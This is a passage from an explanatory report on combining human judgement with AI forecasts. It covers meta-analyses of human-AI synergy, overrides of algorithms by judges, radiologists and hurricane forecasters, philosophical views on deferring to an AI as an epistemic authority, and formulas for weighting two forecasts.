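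Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Airports test their security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans they check. An organization could similarly plant a flawed forecast from time to time and see whether anyone objects before acting on it.

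## Does human revision improve an AI forecast?

Letting people override an AI forecast is useful only if their changes tend to improve it. To find out, researchers need to measure how well the person forecasts alone, how well the AI forecasts alone, and how well the person forecasts with the AI. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it, while synergy means that the two together do better than either alone.

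Suppose an analyst has an average Brier score of 0.20 without help (lower is better), an AI forecaster scores 0.12 on the same questions, and the analyst scores 0.15 after seeing and revising the AI's forecasts. This is augmentation, because the analyst did better with the AI than alone, but not synergy, because the AI's unrevised forecasts were better still. A seller could truthfully advertise that the AI makes analysts 25% more accurate, even though the analyst's company would get more accurate forecasts by using the AI's unchanged.

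### Augmentation without synergy

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In the 2024 version, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better on average than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. People with AI tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

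The October 2026 update covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI, and shares almost no studies with the first. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If results follow a bell curve, someone with AI would do better than someone without it about 65% of the time. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse (0.18 to 0.52) than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

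The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, also tested the AI alone. Most researchers didn't check whether the human added anything, and those who did may have studied unusual tasks. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20 but was still clearly different from zero.

The test is also slightly unfair to the human-AI pair. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the pair with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone in the same experiment, and the one that did better was usually somewhat lucky. A leader has to decide whose forecast to use before seeing the results. Picking the winner afterwards probably explains part of the pair's worse performance, mostly in small experiments where the human and the AI were closely matched.

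Results varied a great deal between experiments, and some of the differences are informative:

- AI helped people more when it was better than they were at the task. This was mainly so for decisions. On creative tasks, people and AI performed about equally well.
- Pairs did better, by both measures, when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task.
- People gained more from AI that explained its output, although there was no reported effect of explanations on synergy.
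- Online crowdworkers gained less than other participants.

These patterns are only suggestive. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide up the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Gains over people alone were also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

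AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from another company agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions about which papers to include, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

For a leader making a forecast, the larger problem is that the averages combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, and most of the tasks have little to do with predicting events. The averages suggest that synergy is hard to achieve, but they don't show whether a particular expert should revise a particular forecast.

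### Overrides in companies, courts and hospitals

Company planners have revised software's forecasts for decades, for example by changing an estimate of next month's sales before the factory orders materials. In 2009 Robert Fildes and three colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 such forecasts from four supply-chain companies. At three of the four, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often made the forecasts worse, a result that *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also cites. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

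A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they have information the forecast lacks. Someone who raises a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,600 may have heard about a promotion that isn't in the sales history. Someone who raises it to 1,030 is more likely to be reacting to noise or showing that they have reviewed the forecast. The software in these companies was far simpler than a current AI forecaster, which might have detected the promotion without a planner's help.

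American judges who set bail often see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again, but they can override its recommendation. It is hard to measure whether overrides improve decisions, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. In a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used statistical methods to estimate these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

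The other 10% beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to dramatic events. These results quantify the broken-leg argument that useful exceptions exist but few people are good at spotting them. A court that looked only at average performance would conclude that judges should never override the algorithm, and would lose the good overrides along with the bad.

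In an experiment first released in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw background information about the patient. The background information improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but on average the AI's probabilities did not.

The AI's probabilities contained useful information, but the radiologists combined them badly with their own judgments. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own. They also treated those predictions as independent of theirs, when both were based largely on the same X-ray. If a radiologist and an AI both classify a shadow as likely pneumonia, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same odd shadow could have misled both. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to assign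 a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist revise the AI's answer. Vaccaro's finding about dividing up the work is consistent with this.

### An experiment in which people did improve on the AI

Baek and colleagues found synergy in a game about ordering stock. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants each managed three products, with sales data taken from real products. They decided how much to order in each period without knowing future demand, and some orders arrived late or not at all. A standard formula suggested an order, and in some versions of the game a language model could revise that suggestion before the participant saw it.

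| Who made the decision | Average score (higher means more profit) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, revised by a person | 0.466 |
| Formula, revised by a language model | 0.482 |
| Formula, revised by a language model and then by a person | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People improved on the language model when they made the final decision, but not when they only gave it occasional guidance. They were most useful when the model was wrong about the situation, for example when it failed to detect that an order had been lost.

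Baek and colleagues estimated that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or it would have done alone. An average gain like this doesn't show that by itself, because it could also arise if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of scores among people with and without the model. Suppose that 20% of people reach a certain profit without the model, 60% reach it with the model, and the model alone falls short of it. Then at least 40% of people must have reached a profit with the model that neither they nor it would have reached alone.

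Because there were only three products, the result could depend heavily on a few situations that the model happened to handle badly. The game also favoured human revision, because players saw what happened after each order and could adjust before the next one. Someone forecasting an election sees only one outcome, when it is too late to revise the forecast.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on forecasting with a language model. The researchers asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the dollar's value in roubles. Everyone had to use an assigned chatbot at least once. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group used the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates.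 The control group used a much weaker model that would not give forecasts.

The table shows the average error in each group, scaled so that questions about roubles and refugees can be compared. Lower is better.

| Question | Control | "Superforecaster" assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
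| Bitcoin's network hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar against the rouble | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average without the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

In a study by Schoenegger and colleagues, both AI assistants reduced forecasters' average error, the good one by 24% and the biased one by 28%. This is odd because the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the biased one's errors ranged from 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the good one.

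Much of the oddity comes from the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, which measures the network's computing power. Many participants seem to have entered something like Bitcoin's price instead, a far smaller number, and people with the biased assistant were less likely to do this. Without that question, the improvements are 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. That result is more sensible, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to remove the question after seeing the data, and the biased assistant's users still did better on two of the remaining five questions.

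Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that even a bad forecaster helped because talking through the numbers made people think harder. Another possible explanation is that participants could type in any number, and even a poor assistant shows roughly how large the answer should be. Some guesses were so extreme that the researchers had to discard the highest and lowest 5% in every group, though they had planned to do this only for the control group. If the assistants mainly prevented wild guesses, they would help less with probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

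The biased assistant may also have made the group's median forecast worse while making its members more accurate. Without the hash rate question, the error of the median forecast was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. Wild guesses in opposite directions hardly affect a median, but an assistant that pushes everyone the same way shifts it. An organization that pools its staff's forecasts could therefore get a less accurate pooled forecast even if each person improves. But with the hash rate included, the biased assistant's group had the most accurate median, so this result also depends on one question.

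At most, the experiment shows that AI assistants can improve people's forecasts. It did not compare people who revised the AI's forecasts with the AI alone, and it had no group without a chatbot. The assistants helped more and less skilled forecasters by about the same amount, but skill was judged mainly from three short questions. Having 991 participants doesn't make up for having only six forecasting questions, because a single surprise in the currency market affects everyone's score.

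GPT-4 Turbo could not search the web, and current AI forecasters are much better. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where adding a human to a computer made a decisive difference for about ten years, until computers became too strong. If forecasting follows the same path, evidence that people improve on an AI forecaster will go out of date, first on questions where the AI can find everything the person knows.

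### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

Hurricane forecasting is a useful test of human revision because experts revise machine forecasts every day and soon learn how accurate the results were. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm up to five days ahead and issues a new forecast every six hours. Its forecasters start from the output of many computer models and write an official forecast of the storm's path (its track) and wind speed (its intensity). In 2025, a new AI model from Google DeepMind became one of their sources.

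*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts with DeepMind's on identical sets of cases. It scored a version of DeepMind's forecast that was ready in time for forecasters to use. The table gives the average error in track forecasts, in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 miles).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
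|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The forecasters would have predicted most tracks more accurately by adopting DeepMind's forecast unchanged. Its errors were 18% smaller than theirs three days ahead in the Atlantic, and 27% smaller four days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters still beat nearly every other model that year, and their Pacific track forecasts set accuracy records at every range from one to five days.

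The official intensity forecasts for the eastern Pacific had errors 7% to 21% smaller than DeepMind's at every range. In the Atlantic, the two sets of errors were within 1.5 knots of each other throughout. The Pacific result doesn't prove that human judgement made the difference, because the forecasters also had other models to draw on. An automatic blend of models called HCCA predicted Pacific intensity about as well as they did.

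The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* states that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, and better than any individual model's, but this was not true of track forecasts in 2025. Hogsett also describes 2025 as a season of experimentation, with forecasters still learning how far to trust the new models. It was reasonable at the time to give an untested model less weight than it turned out to deserve.

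A year of feedback doesn't seem to have closed the gap. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported figures up to September 6 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. DeepMind's track forecasts were again better than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days, while the two were about equally accurate on intensity. These figures are interim, and an official comparison for 2026 is probably some months away, since the center published its review of the 2025 season at the end of March 2026.

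One explanation is that forecasters aim for consistency as well as accuracy. Computer forecasts can swing from one run to the next, and officials can't call off an evacuation and order it again every six hours. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had by far the smallest track errors, but the early ones jumped around much more than the official forecasts. A steadier forecast may lead to better decisions even if it is less accurate, but users learn late about a change that turns out to be real. The center could avoid this trade-off by publishing its most accurate estimate alongside a steadier one for planning.

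Human revision may also help more in unusual cases, such as when a storm strengthens by 30 knots or more within a day, which forecasters have long found hard to predict. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did, and had a better balance of hits against misses and false alarms. DeepMind's model was available for only the last of those three seasons, so this is mostly evidence that people improved on older models.

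The samples are smaller than they look. The five-day Atlantic comparison for 2025 uses 59 forecasts, but many are successive forecasts of the same storm, so one unusual storm can affect a dozen of them. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the 2026 Atlantic season had 10 named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model put Isaias's landfall in the Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. The forecast was impressive, but one storm is little evidence of how often forecasters should abandon their other models.

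### Which overrides are worth making

People improved on the machine's output mostly when they had information it lacked. This was true of the judges with relevant private information, the players who noticed a lost order and, probably, the planners who made large changes. A leader who wants to change an AI forecast should therefore be able to name the missing fact. For example, a regulator's statement yesterday that it will reject the application is a good reason to move from 60% to 10%, but a feeling that 60% is a bit high is a poor reason to move to 55%.

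Small changes are also hardly worth the trouble, because the Brier score squares errors. Correctly moving from 20% to 50% improves the expected score by 0.09. Correctly moving from 20% to 23% improves it by 0.0009, so it takes a hundred such corrections to match the larger one. (Near 0% or 100%, a small change can matter more to a decision than this score suggests.)

Small changes do little damage for the same reason. If a manager would otherwise ignore the AI altogether, letting them adjust its forecast slightly, as Dietvorst and colleagues did with their participants, can keep them using it with little loss of accuracy. A company whose managers already use the forecasts could instead ask for a written reason for changes and ignore any change of less than, say, ten points. It should check most carefully the changes that move a forecast in the direction the manager hopes for, because Fildes's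 planners were optimistic.

It can take many overrides to learn whether a person's changes improve an AI's forecasts. Suppose the AI says 30% each time, a manager changes it to 50%, and the true chance is 50%. The manager's score will be worse than the AI's on half of the questions. It takes about 100 such overrides before the average gain is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the manager instead moves from 30% to 70%, and 70% is right, about 20 are enough. Hurricane forecasters can collect that many cases in a season. A chief executive who overrides an AI forecast five times a year can't. The executive would learn more from the pooled record of everyone in the company who makes similar changes.

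## Should an AI forecast replace your own judgement or be added to it?

A finance director thinks a customer has a 40% chance of going bankrupt this year. An AI forecaster with a much better record on such questions gives 15%. The director could adopt 15% and set aside the reasons for the 40% estimate, or keep those reasons and treat the forecast as one more piece of evidence. Philosophers have argued about this choice for years, mostly with doctors and scientists in mind. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) is an attempt to organize the debate.

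### The case for replacing it

Philosophers call the policy of replacing your own reasons "preemption". The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea to explain how authority works in law. For example, two companies that take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to act on the ruling instead of weighing it alongside their own arguments. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in a 2012 book. She argues that the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for believing or doubting it. On this view, people may remember their old reasons, but those reasons should no longer affect what they believe.

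*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) defines preemption for probabilities as adopting the authority's number solely because the authority holds it. An authority has to be substantially better placed than you on the topic, so someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78%. By this standard, the best AI forecasters may be authorities for many managers on tournament-style questions, but not for superforecasters.

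The main argument for preemption, which also comes from Raz, is about track records:

1. On some kind of question, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you always adopt the authority's answer, you will be right just as often.
3. If you also weigh your own reasons, they make a difference only when they lead you to reject the authority's answer.
4. When the two of you disagree, the authority is more likely to be right, and you have no way to tell which disagreements are the exceptions.
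5. So weighing your own reasons makes you less accurate than the authority.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 80 and a manager on 65. They disagree on 35 questions, and the AI is right on 25 of those. If the manager overrules the AI on seven of the 35, chosen no better than at random, about five right answers become wrong and two wrong answers become right, which leaves the manager with 77 right answers.

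Step 4 is the weak point. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey suggests deferring unless you are certain the authority is wrong. This would beat 80 if your certainty were a good guide, but often it isn't, and it wasn't for most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm. A defender of preemption can also reply that if you can spot the authority's mistakes on certain questions, it was never an authority for you on those questions.

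The argument has a further problem with probabilities, because you can move your estimate part of the way towards the other forecast. The adviser described earlier had a typical error half the size of the other person's. Fully adopting the adviser's forecast cuts that person's squared error by 75%, while giving it a weight of 0.8 cuts it by 80%. The worse forecaster's opinion still helps because it reflects information that the better one lacks. This gain can vanish if you and the adviser work from the same news and tend to make the same mistakes.

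### The case for adding it

The rival position is the total evidence view, which treats an authority's opinion as one reason to weigh alongside your own. Lackey thinks this is always the right approach. Jäger and Katherine Dormandy are more moderate and accept that preemption can suit someone who knows nothing about a topic and has a highly reliable source.

One objection to replacing your own judgement with an authority's is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed, but he didn't know whether the instructor had considered his calculations. Similarly, someone using an AI forecaster often doesn't know whether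 the forecast takes their own reasoning into account.

Oddly, preemption also requires you to stop relying on a good reason for your belief even when the authority agrees with you. Dormandy argues that your reason and the authority's agreement together can support the belief better than the agreement alone. Preemptionists answer that this risks counting the same evidence twice, as with the director who heard that a supplier's factory had flooded. That reply works only if the authority already has your reason. Even then, the reason is worth remembering, because the authority may turn out to have made a mistake elsewhere.

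Critics also worry that preemption requires uncritical deference. In a standard example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Zagzebski replies that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, another defender of preemption, points out that lay people can test an authority without expert knowledge, for example by looking for logical mistakes. If an AI forecaster gives a 30% chance that a law passes by March and a 20% chance that it passes by June, someone who knows nothing about the law can tell that at least one number is wrong.

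These tests don't catch every bad authority. Lackey describes people raised among white supremacists or terrorists, who choose authorities based on the beliefs they were raised with and then have no reasons left to question them. Jäger replies that a real authority must actually be better placed to judge, not just seem so, and that racist leaders aren't. This defends the definition of authority but doesn't help anyone who has already picked the wrong one. For AI forecasts, the best protection is probably a public track record that the seller doesn't control.

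Jäger's main concern is that people who defer to a forecast may not understand it. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not to throw it out and memorize the answer. Likewise, a director who has simply adopted 15% can't tell the board what would raise it to 50%. This is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that 15% is less accurate than a number the director could defend.

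### Lange's rule for AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that these objections are stronger against AI than against human experts. A system's impressive record may lead people to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, and many systems give an answer with no visible reasoning or sign of doubt. This description fits X-ray-reading programs better than AI forecasters, which usually give a probability, an explanation and a list of sources.

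Lange proposes that people defer to an AI with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds. The examples in this table are invented.

| Ground for withholding deference | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | A system tested on elections and share prices forecasts whether a new manager will resign |
| The system shows systematic bias or recurring errors | It has been too optimistic about each of the company's last six building projects |
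| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | A superforecaster with a similar record gives 60% where the system gives 25% |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The director has seen unpublished sales figures |

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, in which the AI's output is added to the user's reasons rather than replacing them. But the rule ends with "Otherwise, U defers", where U is the user. If deferring means adopting the AI's number, the user's ordinary reasons have no effect whenever none of the four grounds applies, just as under preemption. If it only means giving the AI's number a lot of weight, the rule differs from preemption but leaves the amount of weight unspecified.

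The two views also differ little over the exceptions. A preemptionist can accept the first two by saying that the system is not an authority outside its domain or where it is biased, and Grundmann already counts disagreement among authorities as a reason for doubt. The views differ mainly over new evidence, which Lange lets the user either give to the AI for an updated forecast or weigh against the AI's conclusion.

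Almost anyone can find something that an AI plausibly didn't consider, so a loose reading of that last exception would permit the overrides that usually make forecasts worse. Lange hopes that watching for exceptions will maintain people's skills. That is plausible, but people who rarely find an exception may stop looking, as users of reliable automation often do.

Lange thinks few current systems deserve default deference. To deserve it, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. For the best AI forecasters, live tournaments provide much of the evidence of accuracy and the continuing checks, but only on the kinds of question the tournaments include.

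Adding an AI forecast to your own judgement, unlike replacing your judgement with it, also allows an answer that neither gave, such as 25% when the director says 40% and the AI 15%. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use "reliance" for cases where the final answer is always either the human's or the AI's. They argue that if a person and an AI have repeatedly done better together than either did alone, this is evidence that their way of combining answers is reliable for that task. An organization could therefore use its track record to choose between replacing and adding, at least for questions it faces often.

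### Treating a source as an expert

Deference also has a mathematical form. To treat a source as an expert on an event A is to follow this rule:

P(A, given that the source's probability for A is x) = x

If the source gives 70%, you believe 70%, whatever your starting estimate was. This rule therefore captures the requirement, under preemption, that you adopt the authority's number.

Good calibration supports the rule only for someone who knows nothing else relevant. Ada, the analyst who gave every port a 30% chance of a strike, was perfectly calibrated. A manager with no other information could reasonably adopt her 30% for port 3, but a manager who knew that the dockers there had already voted to strike should not adopt it.

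How you should use knowledge that a source lacks depends on why the source deserves deference. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004) distinguishes a "database expert", who has more information than you, from an "analyst expert", who is better at judging what the information implies. You can adopt a database expert's forecast if the expert knows everything relevant that you know. If you know something relevant that the expert doesn't, the forecast doesn't account for all your evidence.

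With an analyst expert, you can defer to the expert's judgement and still use your own information. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls such an adviser a "guru", and recommends believing what you expect the guru would believe if given your extra evidence. The rule becomes:

P(A, given that the source would give x if it also had my evidence) = x

An AI forecaster can be both kinds of expert. It may have read hundreds of sources that a manager has not, and it may be better at turning them into a probability. But it rarely has all the relevant information, because the manager knows things that are not public.

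### When the source doubts itself

The simple expert rule contradicts itself if you apply it to everything and the expert is unsure of being the expert. Suppose a bank decides to adopt all the opinions of the better informed of two AI systems, Red and Blue, without knowing which that is. Blue gives an 80% chance that Blue is the better informed one. On the supposition that Blue is better informed, the bank must be 100% sure of that, but adopting all of Blue's opinions would make it only 80% sure. The bank can still learn from a system that is open about its limits.

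One fix is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that this rule is too weak, because you could count as deferring to a source even if you knew it always gave a probability of 80% to the wrong one of two possibilities.

"Deference Done Better" proposes that you defer to a source when you would rather base any decision on its probabilities than on your current ones. It proves that this is equivalent to "total trust", the principle that if you learn the source's estimate of something is at least a certain level, your own estimate should be at least that level too, and likewise for "at most". Deferring in this sense is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by any reasonable measure. A source can pass this test even if it admits it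 may be wrong, but not if it always favours the wrong answer.

Total trust doesn't require you to copy the source's exact number, even when the source has no doubts about itself. In an example from *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same paper, your own probability of rain is 40%, and a forecaster, Alice, gives 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. If you learn that her figure is at least 75%, you raise your probability to 75%. If you learn that it is exactly 75%, you raise yours only to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident. These numbers are consistent if Alice gives 75% five times as often as 100%, and is always right when she gives 100%.

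Suppose you can bet each day, winning $28 if it rains and losing $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Over six days on which Alice gives 75% five times and 100% once, three policies have these expected results:

| Policy | Bets taken | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore Alice and stay at 40% | none | $0 |
| Adopt Alice's number | all six | $18 |
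| Hear Alice's number, then use your own revised estimate | only on the day of 100% | $28 |

Replacing your judgement with Alice's is much better than ignoring Alice, and adding what you know about Alice's overconfidence is better still, provided you are right about it. If events that Alice forecasts at 75% do happen 75% of the time, your caution costs you $15 over the other five days.

### When the leader knows a secret

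Suppose a hotel owner wants to know whether the city council will approve a new tram line this year. The owner's first estimate is 40%. An AI forecaster that has read all the public news gives 20%. Then a councillor who has always opposed the line tells the owner in confidence that they will now vote for it. The owner thinks the councillor is four times as likely to say this if the line is going to be approved as if it isn't.

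| View | What the owner does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preemption | Adopts the AI's forecast | 20% |
| Preemption, but the AI is no longer an authority on this question | Uses only the first estimate and the secret | 73% |
| Total evidence | Weighs the forecast, the secret and any other reasons | Not specified |
| Lange's rule | Withholds deference, then asks the AI again or weighs the evidence | Not specified |
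| Elga's guru rule | Believes what the AI would conclude if it knew the secret | 50%, if the AI also uses a factor of four |
| Total trust | Checks whether the AI's 20% is still better to act on than the owner's own number | Not specified |

The secret multiplies the odds by four, which raises the AI's 20% to 50% and the owner's 40% to 73%. If 50% is right, the owner's 73% is slightly closer than the AI's 20%, so the owner should no longer prefer to act on the AI's number. But both are far off, because the AI's 20% leaves out the secret and the owner's 73% leaves out everything the AI found.

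Grundmann and Jan Constantin defend preemption in cases like this by arguing that the question is no longer in the authority's domain. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a lay person looks up on a clear night and can't see it. The lay person now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's, so the astronomer is no longer an authority on that point. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority when the lay person does see the comet, which is absurd. The defence also has a more practical problem for the hotel owner, because dropping the AI as an authority leads to 73%, which wastes a good forecast.

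The guru rule is the most useful of these for a leader, but the 50% is right only if the owner's earlier reasons add nothing to what the AI has read and the AI's forecast doesn't already allow for the councillor's change of mind. If the local paper has reported rumours of it, a factor of four is too high. The owner may also be a poor judge of how much a private promise is worth, which is a good reason to ask the AI. To keep the secret, the owner could leave out names and ask how often councillors keep such promises and how much one extra vote would change the forecast.

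## How much weight should an AI forecast get?

When a person and an AI both give a numerical forecast, the best weight for each depends on how accurate the person is, how accurate the AI is, and how strongly their errors are correlated. A decision-maker who knows all three can find the best weights with a short calculation. Usually the decision-maker knows them only roughly, and a simpler rule can then be more accurate than calculated weights.

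### The best weights for two estimates

Suppose a company wants to forecast next quarter's sales, in millions of dollars. The AI's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is a, and the finance director's is h. Their errors have a correlation of r. Assume that neither forecaster runs high or low on average. If one does, the company should subtract that bias first.

If the director's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's gets the rest, the average squared error of the mixture is:

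w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

The first two terms are each forecaster's own errors, and the third is the part they share. Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (a² − r·a·h) ÷ (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

Suppose the AI's typical error is 10, the director's is 15 and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The director's weight is then (100 − 45) ÷ (325 − 90), or about 0.23. If the AI forecasts sales of 200 and the director forecasts 230, the best combined forecast is 207. Forecasts combined this way have a typical error of 9.3, a little better than the AI's 10. A plain average has a typical error of 10.2, so the company would do better to use the AI's forecast alone than to average the two.

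The correlation matters a great deal, as the table shows for the same two forecasters.

| Error correlation | Director's best weight | Error with best weights | Error of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 9.8 | 11.9 |

The director's weight reaches zero when r = a ÷ h, which is 0.67 here. The director's estimate then behaves like the AI's estimate plus some unrelated noise. This might happen if the director reads the same news as the AI, draws much the same conclusions and adds a few misreadings. Knowing that the director's estimate is higher than the AI's would not help anyone judge whether the AI's is too high or too low.

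Beyond that point the formula gives the director a negative weight, which moves the forecast away from the director's number. The gain is tiny, and a small error in the estimated correlation would turn it into a loss, so zero is the sensible minimum weight.

A less accurate person can therefore improve the AI's forecast more than a more accurate one. A sales manager might have a typical error of 20, but one unrelated to the AI's because the manager's estimates come from talking to customers. The best mixture of the manager and the AI would then have an error of 8.9, compared with 9.3 from adding the director. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the same condition geometrically. Mixing in a person's estimates helps only if their disagreements with the AI tend to point in the direction that corrects its errors.

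### How similar are human and AI errors?

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) measured the correlation on two sets of forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. It was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments, where people and models predicted the size of each effect, and 0.96 on ForecastBench questions.

The second figure probably exaggerates the problem, because on yes-or-no questions the outcome itself makes forecasters' errors similar. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are 70 points too low, even if they used entirely different evidence. The ForecastBench data are also odd, because the human forecasts have an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of someone who always says 50%.

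Byun and Wilder also asked when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI without being sure how good it is. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better or the person worse to guarantee a gain. Certainty is a strict standard, since a leader would normally accept a good chance of improvement.

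They then tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Only one attempt, telling the model to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation between the AI's errors and people's. The model's average squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.035, but the error of the combined human and AI forecasts fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049.

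### Why a plain average is hard to beat

A 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to calculate the best weights for combining forecasts, but in practice calculated weights often do worse than equal ones. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes the simple average as hard to beat for forecasts of economic growth and unemployment. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data.

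The usual explanation, as with Dawes's prediction formulas, is that weights fitted to a short record partly fit noise. After ten forecasts each, two equally good forecasters with unrelated, bell-shaped errors will appear to differ by as much as 10 and 15 about one time in five. The correlation between their errors is even harder to estimate, and Bates and Granger themselves suggested ignoring it. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes an analysis by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, who showed that if the best weights are close to equal, the noise from estimating them can add more error than the weights remove.

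Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers test for it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same forecasts, the ordinary variability of those forecasts can hide the effect of changing the weights. If a weighted combination fails to beat the simple average, the test may just have been too weak to detect an improvement.

The next table shows what a mistake about the director would cost. The AI's typical error is 10 and the correlation is 0.3 throughout.

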